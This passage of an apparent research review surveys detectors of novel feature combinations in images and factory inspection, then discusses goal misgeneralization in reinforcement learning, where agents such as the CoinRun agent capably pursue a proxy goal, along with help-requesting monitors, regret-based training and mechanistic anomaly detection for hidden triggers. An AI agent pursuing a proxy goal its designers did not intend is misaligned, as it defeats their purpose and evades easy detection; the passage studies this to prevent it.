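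The opposite training set, with only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, has the same marginals as the design above. An additive model can work out the missing combinations from that design, but not from the matched pairs. A novelty detector should flag the new combinations in both cases, while a detector of unreliable answers should flag them more often when the training data don't determine the answer.

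A test should therefore report novelty detection separately from error detection, and the difference can be large. In BROAD, softmax probability distinguished brightened photographs from ordinary ones with an AUROC of only 70.3% on ResNet-50, which still classified 55.6% of the brightened photographs correctly. The AUROC rose to 92.8% when Guille-Escuret and colleagues compared misclassified brightened photographs with correctly classified ordinary ones. Detecting the brightness can still improve a detector's score in that comparison. For new combinations, comparing right and wrong answers among the new combinations alone measures error detection more cleanly, because detecting novelty cannot improve the score when every combination is new.

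## Detectors built to check combinations

Most detectors built specifically for strange arrangements split the input into parts, describe each part, and compare the arrangement with those in the training data. The scores for tables of records make a similar comparison using existing columns, but a photograph has no columns, so the detector first has to find the parts. The list of parts it looks for is a feature vocabulary, and the detector can miss an anomaly involving anything outside that list.

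### Parts of an object

CoOD, the detector that Liu, Chang and colleagues tested on cups with the handle inside, uses the image-text model CLIP without further training. To get its list of components, they asked the language model ChatGPT-4o for about four to six visible parts of each class. The list for a cup is rim, body, handle and base, and the list for most birds is beak, head, wings and tail. The list for a drilling platform includes the sea.

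CoOD finds the parts in a picture by computing heat maps that show which pixels support each name. It crops the picture to the object and makes one copy for each part, blurring everything except that part. This reduces how much the surroundings affect the part's representation.

The component shift score measures how well each part matches its description. For a picture $x$, a class $y$ with component list $\mathcal P_y$, and the copy $x_{yp}$ that isolates part $p$, it is

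$$\mathrm{CSS}(x)=\max_y\;P(y\mid x)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal P_y|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P_y}P(p\mid x_{yp}).$$

Suppose CLIP gives "cup" a probability of 0.8 and each of the four parts 0.9. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the handle looks so odd that its probability falls to 0.3, the score drops to 0.60. But an ordinary handle in an impossible place still looks like a handle, so the score may not change.

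The compositional consistency score is meant to detect the misplaced handle. It compares the picture with a stored 1% of the training images, chosen to be as varied as possible:

1. In each part, CoOD picks the four small patches that best represent it, which gives 16 points for a cup.
2. It pairs these points one to one with points in a stored picture so that the paired patches look as similar as possible.
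3. It finds the shift, rotation, stretch and slant that best moves the first set of points onto the second.
4. It repeats this for the other stored pictures of the class and keeps the one with the smallest remaining distances.

The score averages the similarity of the paired patches, with less weight on pairs that remain far apart:

$$\mathrm{CCS}(x)=\max_y\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal K}e^{-\lVert \mathcal M(e_i)-e_j\rVert^2}\,\langle z_i,z_j\rangle.$$

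Here $\mathcal K$ is the set of pairs, $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the positions of two paired patches, $z_i$ and $z_j$ are their representations, and $\mathcal M$ is the fitted movement. If all 16 pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and line up exactly, the score is 0.9. If the four handle points miss by a distance of 1, the score falls to 0.76. Tilting or enlarging the whole cup has little effect on the score because $\mathcal M$ can undo it, but no single movement of this kind can put a handle back on the outside without also moving the rest of the cup.

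CoOD adds the two scores, giving the second a weight of about 0.2 to 0.5. On the pictures with parts in impossible places, its AUROC was 94.2%, but its FPR95 was 46.4%, so it still accepted almost half of the impossible objects at the usual threshold. ViM's FPR95 was 55.4%. On the regrouped ImageNet classes, CoOD had an AUROC of 75.4% and an FPR95 of 66.7%, compared with an FPR95 of 78.0% for maximum concept matching.

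Much of the improvement may come from adding part names rather than from checking how the parts are arranged. Liu, Chang and colleagues also tested a fast version that compares the whole picture's representation with the part names, without locating the parts or checking their positions. It reached 81.1% on the impossible pictures, while maximum concept matching, which uses only class names, reached 54.5%. Adding part names therefore accounts for about two thirds of CoOD's lead over that method. The researchers didn't test the consistency score separately on these pictures, so how much it contributes to the rest of the lead is unknown.

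The full version is also slow, processing at most 1.5 images a second, compared with 89 for maximum concept matching and 85 for the fast version. Liu, Chang and colleagues attribute this mainly to their general-purpose tools for finding and matching parts, which specialised networks could replace.

The component list limits what CoOD can detect. When the researchers told the language model to add at least one rare or irrelevant part to each class, AUROC on ordinary outliers fell by only 0.1 points, so extra entries do little harm. A missing entry is more serious, because if "handle" is not on the list, CoOD places no points specifically on the handle, and moving it may leave the consistency score unchanged. CoOD's part scores would probably also miss a gull in a forest, because the gull's beak, head, wings and tail are in their usual places and CoOD crops or blurs away most of the forest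 before checking the parts.

Detectors can also make the opposite error and raise a false alarm on a normal object in an unusual position. The researchers tested this with ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects photographed at odd angles and in cluttered rooms. On 104 classes, CoOD's FPR95 was 10.0% when the normal images came from ImageNet and 23.9% when they came from ObjectNet. For maximum concept matching, the figures were 23.8% and 40.0%. FPR95 is measured after resetting the threshold so that 95% of the ObjectNet photographs pass, which lets more outliers through. An operator who kept the ImageNet threshold would probably get more false alarms instead.

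### Objects in a scene

*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) presents a detector called OCO that doesn't need a list of parts. It divides a picture among six "slots", each a list of 256 numbers. The slots start with random values, compete for regions of the picture, and update their numbers from the regions they win. After a few rounds, each slot usually represents one object or part of an object.

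A classifier assigns each slot its most likely known class. OCO counts the slots in each class to get a pattern, such as four slots for "dog" and two for "cat", and stores every training pattern that has at least two classes. A new picture falls into one of three cases, each with its own formula for how normal the picture is. Let $P$ be the model's confidence in its class for the whole picture, $p'$ the confidence of the most confident slot, and $p$ the confidence of the most confident slot for another class. The last column uses $P=0.9$, $p'=0.9$ and $p=0.5$.

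| Case | Pattern | Normality score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | All slots name the same class | $P\,p'$ | 0.81 |
| Typical | Several classes, in a stored pattern | $1-(1-p')(1-p)$, averaged over the other classes | 0.95 |
| Atypical | Several classes, in a pattern not stored | $p'$ | 0.90 |

An unfamiliar pattern therefore doesn't trigger a flag by itself. It only changes the formula, which in this example lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.90. That is still higher than the score for a picture whose slots all agree.

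With 200 classes and six slots, about 96 billion patterns are possible, so most of the unfamiliar ones are missing by chance. This is a good reason not to flag them all. OCO also treats four slots for "dog" and two for "cat" as a different pattern from three of each. In a test with 200 ImageNet classes, 54.9% of normal pictures had a typical pattern, and the rest were single or atypical. Among photographs of plants and animals outside those classes, 67.9% were atypical.

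The names in a pattern are also only the classifier's best guesses. In one photograph of a kelpie, a breed of dog, the classifier labeled the slots covering the background "slug" and "stick insect". Such errors could still be useful if they were consistent. If the classifier usually labeled forests "stick insect" and no training picture paired that label with a gull, a gull in a forest would have an atypical pattern. The study doesn't test this.

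All the outlier collections used to test OCO contain things outside the known classes. A classifier with no label for penguins may label one part of a penguin "auk" and another "camel", and the odd pair is then a sign of a new object. These benchmarks don't test whether OCO would also flag two known objects that had never appeared together.

The same limit applies to Dai and colleagues' introductory example, a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea. A conventional classifier labels it "dog" with 52.9% confidence, and OCO lowers this to 20.8%. But sharks are not among the known classes in this example, so the drop may come from the unfamiliar animal rather than the pairing.

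The patterns contribute little even on new classes. Training the slots to reconstruct the network's representation of the picture, as well as to name its class, raised average AUROC from 90.8% to 92.8%, and adding the three formulas then raised it to 93.7%. Results were best with six slots and dropped sharply with more, because a single object then occupies several slots and gets several names.

### Factory products

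Detectors built to check combinations score far higher than PatchCore's 69% on the logical anomalies in MVTec LOCO, such as a bag with the wrong screws. Some find named parts, some compare the picture's overall contents without naming parts, and others ask a language model about the picture.

LogiCo, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, uses a list of part names that someone supplies for each product, such as "peach" and "orange". The program assigns every small region of a picture to the best-matching name, then replaces the region's representation with the average for that part in the picture. This removes information about scratches and textures but keeps information about which parts are where.

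During training, the program deletes, swaps, adds or partly erases parts of a normal picture, and a network learns to reconstruct the original picture's representation. At test time, the detector treats a region as suspicious if the picture differs from the reconstruction there. A second network examines only the map of part names, where counting errors are easier to find. On logical anomalies, the reconstruction network alone had an AUROC of 90.9%, the map network alone had 85.6%, and the two together had 96.9%. The complete detector, which also looks for structural defects, scored 96.5% and processed 17.4 images a second.

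Two other part-based detectors are PSAD, which learns to outline parts from a few hand-labelled pictures, and CSAD, which groups regions into parts without manual labels.

Set-based detectors check combinations without naming the parts. SINBAD, by Cohen and colleagues, describes a picture by the distribution of its region representations. *UniSLAD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that needs no training. It combines region representations from two pretrained networks into a summary of the whole picture, then measures the summary's Mahalanobis distance from those of normal pictures. A plain average can hide a small part, so *UniSLAD* combines an average that gives extra weight to strong responses with one that leaves out the most extreme values. This raised AUROC on logical anomalies from 89.7% to 91.6%.

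Detectors based on language models start from a written description of what is normal. LogicAD turns each picture into text and compares the text with logical formulas, using only one normal picture as a reference. LogicQA answers a checklist of questions about each picture and needs only three normal pictures. The table gives AUROC from the detectors' own papers, as compiled by Li, Yang and colleagues and by Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *EviRef*.

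| Detector | Type | All logical anomalies | Screw bags only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSAD | Part-based | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| CSAD | Part-based | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| UniSLAD | Set-based | 91.6% | 78.5% |
| SINBAD | Set-based | 91.2% | 81.1% |
| LogicQA | Language model | 87.6% | 71.5% |
| LogicAD | Language model | 86.0% | 83.8% |

The LogicAD figures may include structural anomalies, since Li, Yang and colleagues list them as averages over both kinds.

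Screw bags account for much of the difference between part-based and set-based methods. Washers look much like nuts, and some bags are wrong only because a screw is slightly too long. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that comparing summaries misses these details, while finding the parts preserves them but requires extra annotation.

Differences of a few points between part-based detectors mean little. CSAD scored 96.7% in its own paper, 92.6% when Zhang and colleagues ran it, and 97.7% in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026). LogiCo's score fell from 96.5% to 94.5% when Ji, Lu and colleagues ran it in *SGDB* (2026). It scored only 84.2% on screw bags, so having a list of parts doesn't guarantee that the program can tell them apart.

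Ji and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for images and text. It reached 74.2% on LOCO's logical anomalies, but only 55.3% on screw bags and 62.8% on pushpins. It is small by late-2026 standards, so larger models may well do better.

### Changed lighting, backgrounds and positions

LOCO's normal test pictures come from the same controlled set-up as its training pictures, so a detector that flags anything unusual raises few false alarms on this benchmark. It could raise more in a real factory, where a lamp can fade or someone can move the camera.

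Efe and Temizel simulated such changes. They left each test picture unchanged, darkened it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank its contents by 5%, 10% or 15%, choosing at random among the seven options. None of these changes affects whether the product is correct. The table includes SALAD, a detector that learns what normal maps of parts look like, and LogSAD, which checks pictures against stored normal features and against rules developed from a language model's suggestions.

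| Detector | AUROC, original pictures | AUROC, mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The two detectors that did best on the original pictures lost the most. For CSAD, most of the loss remained even when all the pictures had the same lighting or zoom, so adjusting the threshold would not fix it. SALAD mostly kept its ranking within each condition, but its scores shifted between conditions, so a separate threshold for each condition could repair much of its loss.

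The classifier by Efe and Temizel kept performing well even though its training included no changes in brightness or zoom. For the training data, a person describes the product, a language model proposes 20 ways to violate the description, and an image editor applies them to normal pictures. The classifier learns to separate the edited pictures from the originals, and it never compares a new picture with stored normal ones. Efe and Temizel suggest that this training helps because both kinds of picture share lighting and camera position, but they haven't established the cause.

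A classifier may still miss a wrong combination, as LOCO's juice bottles illustrate. Normal bottles contain cherry, orange or banana juice, and each has the matching fruit on its label. If they all share one "normal" class, the classifier may learn that every juice and every fruit picture is acceptable without learning which belong together. Efe and Temizel therefore group the normal pictures automatically and give each group its own class. When training also included changes in brightness and zoom, adding the grouping and changing nothing else raised average AUROC on the original pictures from 92.9% to 94.9%. The method still depends on the list of possible violations, and Efe and Temizel did not measure how well it detects kinds of anomaly outside that list.

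Huang and colleagues tested detectors on VID-AD, a dataset with ten scenes photographed under five conditions: white, cable and mesh backgrounds, low light, and blur. PatchCore averaged 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. SINBAD reached 81.8% and CSAD 81.9%, though CSAD fell from 87.8% on white backgrounds to 76.1% on cables.

Their own detector, EviRef, averaged 92.1%. It first learns what the parts look like against a white background and uses this to label the parts in all the other pictures. It then separately compares the area each part covers, the parts' relative positions, and the CLIP representation of the whole picture with those of normal pictures.

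Most of these scores are weak evidence of how the detectors would handle a sudden change of conditions, because the detectors received 50 normal pictures from each condition. Huang and colleagues also ran EviRef with normal pictures from the white background only, and its average on the other four conditions fell from 91.9% to 86.0%. Used alone, the whole-picture comparison lost 11.4 points, while area and position lost only 3.4 and 2.4. Describing a picture by its parts protects against changes in appearance, provided the program still recognises the parts.

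But the whole-picture comparison catches unfamiliar objects that the others can miss. In one test picture, tomatoes and a potato had replaced some of the normal fruit. EviRef had no entry for either, so it labelled them as kiwis and oranges, and the area and position scores changed only moderately. The whole-picture score was much higher, and EviRef flagged the picture. A detector that relied entirely on its list of parts could have accepted it.

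EviRef also raises false alarms on harmless arrangements. It gave a normal tray of cookies, rotated by about 45 degrees, a higher anomaly score than 86% of the anomalous pictures in the same test. It measures positions relative to the edges of the picture, so it scores a rotated tray as if its contents were in the wrong places. Across all five conditions, its AUROC on the cookie scene was only 71.6%.

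In one VID-AD scene, each rope has a label with a colour word that must match the rope's colour, so a mismatch is a particularly clear case of a wrong combination. EviRef scored 72.9% on this scene using a text reader that compares the word with the colour. The reader raised the average over all ten scenes from 88.9% to 92.1% without affecting the other nine, so the rope scene must have scored only about 41% without it. Some rope anomalies involve length instead of colour, but the result suggests that general checks of area, position and appearance are not enough when a rule links two specific features.

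### Written rules

SGDB, the detector by Ji and colleagues, states such links explicitly. One part of the program names and counts the objects, and another measures their lengths and positions. A third matches the measurements to the named objects and checks them against a set of rules. A person writes the rules about counts, such as "two bolts", while the allowed ranges for lengths and positions come from normal pictures. If a measurement $m$ should lie between $L$ and $U$, the penalty is

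$$r=\frac{\max(0,\;L-m,\;m-U)}{b},$$

where $b$ sets the scale. In one bag, SGDB measured a screw at 428 pixels when the allowed range was 196 to 363. It flagged the bag and reported which rule had failed, which is more useful to an inspector than a bare anomaly score.

SGDB reached 98.2% on LOCO's logical anomalies and 93.6% on VID-AD. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Ji and colleagues looked at the public test pictures while developing the method. SGDB also needs normal pictures with labelled parts. LogiCode reduces the programming work because, as Efe and Temizel describe it, experts extract the rules from normal pictures and a language model turns them into code.

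At its chosen threshold, SGDB wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal pictures on LOCO and 11.4% on VID-AD. The VID-AD rate is close to what we would expect from how the threshold is set. Each VID-AD task has only ten normal pictures for setting it, and the rule amounts to using the highest of their scores. If scores never tie, a new normal picture has a one in eleven chance, or about 9%, of scoring higher than all ten. More normal pictures would allow a more precise threshold without changing the rules.

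A detector that checks rules can still misread the picture. SGDB accepted a tray of cookies with a quantity error because the tray passed all nine checks. It counted two yellow cookies, one black cookie, one square dish and one round dish, as the rules required. Either it miscounted, or the error involved something that no rule covered.

Unlike any comparison with training pictures, rules can allow a combination that has never occurred before. Someone could specify that a tray may face any direction, or that a gull may appear over any background, and the detector would accept these combinations without having seen an example. This is practical in a factory, where the product already has a specification. A collection of ordinary photographs has none, so its owner would have to decide which of the many missing combinations are acceptable.

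## New combinations and goal misgeneralization

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes the actions that earn reward more likely. When its surroundings change, the agent may lose its skills and get stuck or wander, which is a failure of capability. Or it may keep its skills but use them for something other than what its designers rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization as this second outcome, in which the agent still acts capably in the new environment but appears to pursue a different reward, and so earns little of the original one.

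An agent with a misgeneralized goal does badly even by the reward its designers used in training, and they may have chosen that reward perfectly. With a badly chosen reward, the agent would instead score highly while doing something they didn't want.

Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. In training, a program generated a different layout for each level but always put the coin at the right end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the right end, still avoiding the obstacles. The agent had learned the proxy goal "move right" because in training it earned the same reward as "get the coin".

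To separate the two kinds of failure formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ through an environment. Either an agent was heading for some goal, or a "device" was following fixed habits without one. Averaging over possible reward functions $R$ and possible devices $d$ gives

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

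where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower is more probable, so the path looks goal-directed. For a path that got stuck, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers relied on watching what the agent did.

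### A familiar coin in a familiar place

If we treat the coin's position as a single feature, a coin in the middle of a level is a new value of that feature. But we can also describe each moment of play with two features, the agent's position and whether a coin is beside it.

| | No coin beside the agent | Coin beside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the level | Training | New |
| Right end | New | Training |

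Both missing cells combine familiar values. The two training cells share neither a row nor a column, so the training data don't determine what belongs in the mismatched cells, as with birds that always match their backgrounds. A rule that gives ten points for a coin anywhere and one that gives ten points for reaching the end both fit every training level.

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved their agent's results, and more random placement improved them further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent also collected coins in the other 80%, where no coin had appeared during training.

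The table method for combinations suggests why this could work. The last fifth of the level now appears both with a coin beside the agent and without one, which links those cells of the table. If the reward is one amount for the place plus another for the coin, comparing these two cases shows that the coin is worth 10 points. The middle without a coin is worth nothing, so the middle with one must be worth 10 points.

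But an agent may fail to learn the right goal even when the training data are enough to identify it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. With any region larger than a single square, the cheese is no longer always in the corner, yet the agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

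### An argument for relying on a detector

If goal misgeneralization happens on new combinations, a detector of new combinations might protect against it. The argument has four steps:

1. A wrong goal shows only where the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different actions.
2. Situations of this kind are new combinations of familiar features.
3. A detector of new combinations would flag them.
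4. The flag would come before the agent does any harm.

Step 1 is close to true by definition if "shows" refers to behaviour. But someone who can read the agent's decision rules may not have to wait for such a situation. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose decision rules form a readable tree. It proposes inspecting the tree to find a misgeneralized goal, and its case study uses a grid game in which the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. Most agents, however, are neural networks without such a tree.

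Researchers can also deliberately build a situation that reveals an agent's goal, but they need to know which possible goals to separate. The CoinRun agent has two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the right end. Moving the coin alone would not have shown whether the actor was also trying to reach the wall or was just moving right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, so its proxy was "move right" instead of "reach the wall".

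### Revealing situations that are not new combinations

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define the relevant kind of shift, a proxy-distinguishing shift, using two types of level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy (way of choosing actions) that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a constant $C$. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The definition doesn't require anything in deployment to be new, because $\alpha$ can be above zero, although it was zero in the original CoinRun experiment.

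Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return on a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, then some policy meets this standard in training, maximizes the proxy return in deployment, and falls short of the best true return there by more than $\beta C$. For example, let 1% of training levels and all deployment levels be distinguishing, with $C=0.5$. Ignoring the true goal lowers the average true return by at most 0.01 in training, but by more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows that training can end with such a policy, but does not establish how often this happens.

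Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy, from 0.001% to 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually lay in the corner, ordinary training produced a misgeneralized goal until the share reached about 10%. In another maze, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent this. At a 1% share, 100,000 training levels in the corner maze would include about 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere. A detector that flags only unseen combinations would therefore miss these cases, even though the agent has learned the wrong goal. A detector that flags rare combinations might catch them, but it would also flag many others.

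Other cases involve new feature values. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They also built a game that rewards opening chests, where opening each chest uses up a key. An agent trained with plentiful chests went out of its way to collect surplus keys when keys were plentiful instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a version of this game with fixed numbers of keys and chests.

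| Test of goal misgeneralization | Training | Deployment | New combination of known values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin anywhere | Yes, with the features "place" and "coin beside the agent" |
| Lines and gems | Yellow line | Yellow gem and red line | No, "gem" and "red" are new values |
| Keys and chests, no distinguishing levels in training | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | No, both numbers are new values |
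| Cheese in the corner, 1% distinguishing levels | Cheese elsewhere in 1% of levels | Cheese elsewhere | No, the combination is rare but present |

So step 2 holds for the best-known example but fails for several others. The reverse claim, that a new combination reveals a wrong goal, is weaker still. Suppose someone describes CoinRun levels by 20 features, such as the colour of the ground and the type of monster. These features form 190 pairs, and only the pair of place and coin separates the two goals. If new combinations were equally likely in every pair, 189 out of 190 flags would have nothing to do with the agent's goal.

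Even moving the coin to a new place often does no harm. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a simple program in *CoinRun* that always moves right and jumps at random. It still collected 55.5% of the randomly placed coins, because they happened to be in its path.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether detectors flag the misplaced coin in time. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right end and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels of the second kind. At each step, it either acted by itself or asked the expert for an action, depending on a score. The researchers compared scores at equal rates of asking, because every request takes the expert's time.

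Five scores measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action, for example by the highest probability it gave to any action, or by the entropy of its action probabilities. The agent did better with any of the five than without help, and no score worked significantly better than another. But the agent asked for help mostly at the right wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin.

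The right wall without a coin is the other combination of place and coin missing from training. The uncertainty scores may therefore have detected a new combination, but one the agent met later than the one that mattered, a coin away from the wall. In CoinRun the delay only wastes time, since standing at the wall is harmless. If reaching the proxy goal did damage, a flag at that point would be too late.

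Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, the one-class detector that measures distance from a fixed centre. One version used the raw image and another the agent's internal representation, from its second-to-last layer. Both did better than the uncertainty scores, though the raw-image version only barely. The researchers suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out. The version using the internal representation asked for help throughout the level, but the researchers found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

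Asking the expert for help at random, with the same probability at every step, worked better than all five uncertainty scores and about as well as Deep SVDD when the number of requests was the same. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests come earlier, so the expert can steer the agent towards the coin before the agent passes it.

To find out how much better a detector could do, two helpers were trained directly on the test levels, which would not be possible in advance for a real system. Each learned when to use the expert's action instead of the agent's, and both far outperformed every other method. The helper that received the image used the expert's action in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the agent's internal representation used the expert's action in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it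 absent. It tended to do so near ledges, where the coin often lay, so its strategy worked without any information about the coin.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation doesn't capture the coin. This would explain why no score computed from it responded at the right moment. In training, the coin added no information beyond position in the level, so the agent had little need to represent it. The evidence isn't proof, because a helper with a good strategy based on ledges has little need to look for weaker signals. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have somewhat affected its actions. But its critic gave about the same estimates for images with and without a coin.

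Step 3 therefore fails for detectors that depend on the agent's representation, and step 4 fails for the uncertainty scores, which reacted after the agent had passed the coin. The image-based helper shows that a timely flag is possible, but it learned from test levels with rewards, information that a detector would not have.

### Later tests of when to ask

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) describes a follow-up experiment by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Deep SVDD and an ensemble of networks did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over. Two simple rules did better. Under one, the agent asks when its highest action probability is below a threshold, and under the other, it asks at random at each step, as in the 2024 experiment.

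The threshold rule succeeds here, unlike in the earlier result, possibly because the set-up has changed. A request at the wall used to get a single action from the expert, but now it gives enough time to go back for the coin. The comparison has also changed, because the baseline now makes its random choice only once per level.

Under the per-step rule, the agent is more likely to ask the expert the longer a level lasts. If it asks with a probability of 0.5% at each step, it has a 39% chance of asking in a level that lasts 100 steps and a 92% chance in one that lasts 500. It rarely asks in levels where it picks up the coin quickly, but usually does in those where it is stuck at the wall. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun, and suggests a version in which the agent dies if it reaches that goal.

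*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control", a broader test of when an agent should yield control to an expert and when it should take control back. The paper compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random was among the stronger methods. Scores based on the agent's action probabilities or logits clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

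They also trained helpers under test conditions, as Trinh and colleagues had done. In 15 of the 19 environments, adding the raw observation improved on using only the agent's internal representation or its output. This suggests that the limits of the agent's own representation are not specific to one game. But YRC-Bench is only indirect evidence about wrong goals. For example, its CoinRun training and test levels differ in difficulty, not in the coin's position, so an agent may need help because the level is too hard.

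### Training on cases that separate the goals

If the revealing situations are available before deployment, training on them may be better than trying to detect them afterwards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. For a policy $\pi$ and a distribution of levels $\Lambda$, the expected regret is

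$$G(\pi;\Lambda)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-V(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $V$ is the expected return under the true goal. Minimax training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest when an adversary chooses the levels. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise its regret by moving the cheese away from the corner, and training continues on those levels.

Their second theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return in deployment, for any shift to levels the adversary could have chosen. A policy that can observe everything about its level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

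Practical methods only approximate such an adversary. PLR stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also trains on altered copies of these levels. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it was robust in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

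Outside small games, the best possible return is usually impossible to calculate, so the practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level. In the game with keys and chests, this made ACCEL do worse than ordinary training, because the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance on levels where chests were scarce. The estimated regret was then too low on those levels, which are the ones that separate the goals.

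Regret has an important advantage over a detector of combinations because nobody has to list the features or guess the proxy goal. But it requires a correct reward on the unusual levels and a way to produce those levels. When training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its alterations could create some.

### Extending the goal to new situations

Armstrong and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for a change so large that concepts valid in training stop being valid. In CoinRun, "the place where the reward is" splits into the coin and the right end of the level. Concept extrapolation means extending such a concept safely to the new environment. Their program for this, ACE, finds several reward functions that fit the training data and uses unlabelled data from the new environment to tell them apart.

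ACE first learned from training levels which situations earned reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward information, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. It used these recordings to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two images. The agent then trained in the new environment for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen function in place of real rewards. A "prudent" version needed no human choice and maximized the average of both functions.

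| Agent | Share of levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, function chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The standard agent did slightly better than a policy of always moving right, perhaps because it avoided monsters and holes, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. ACE did better than both, and in one level it turned back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind, but it still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Unlike the standard agent, ACE also explored and trained in the new environment, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of having two hypotheses. The program is proprietary, so others can't easily check what produced the improvement.

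The method uses new combinations to find out which goals training did not distinguish, rather than raising an alarm for each one. Its success depends on whether the correct goal is among the candidates. Two candidates were enough here, but the passable wall in Langosco and colleagues' experiment shows that at least three goals can lead to the same behavior during training in one environment.

### Looking for unusual causes

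Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual causes of a model's output instead of unusual inputs. It compares the internal process that produced an output with the processes that normally produce similar outputs. This could help detect a model with a hidden trigger, which gives an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason.

Goal misgeneralization can be harder to detect by looking for unusual causes, because its cause may be ordinary. When the coin is in the middle of the level, the CoinRun agent moves right as it did in training, probably through the same internal process. It resembles the two-cue model with weights of 6 and 0, whose output stays the same when the ignored cue changes. A detector of unusual causes could find something if the agent represented the coin and that representation competed with its tendency to move right, but the ledge-seeking helper suggests that the agent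 hardly represents the coin. Looking at the critic instead would not obviously help, since it gives high estimates near the wall with or without a coin.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

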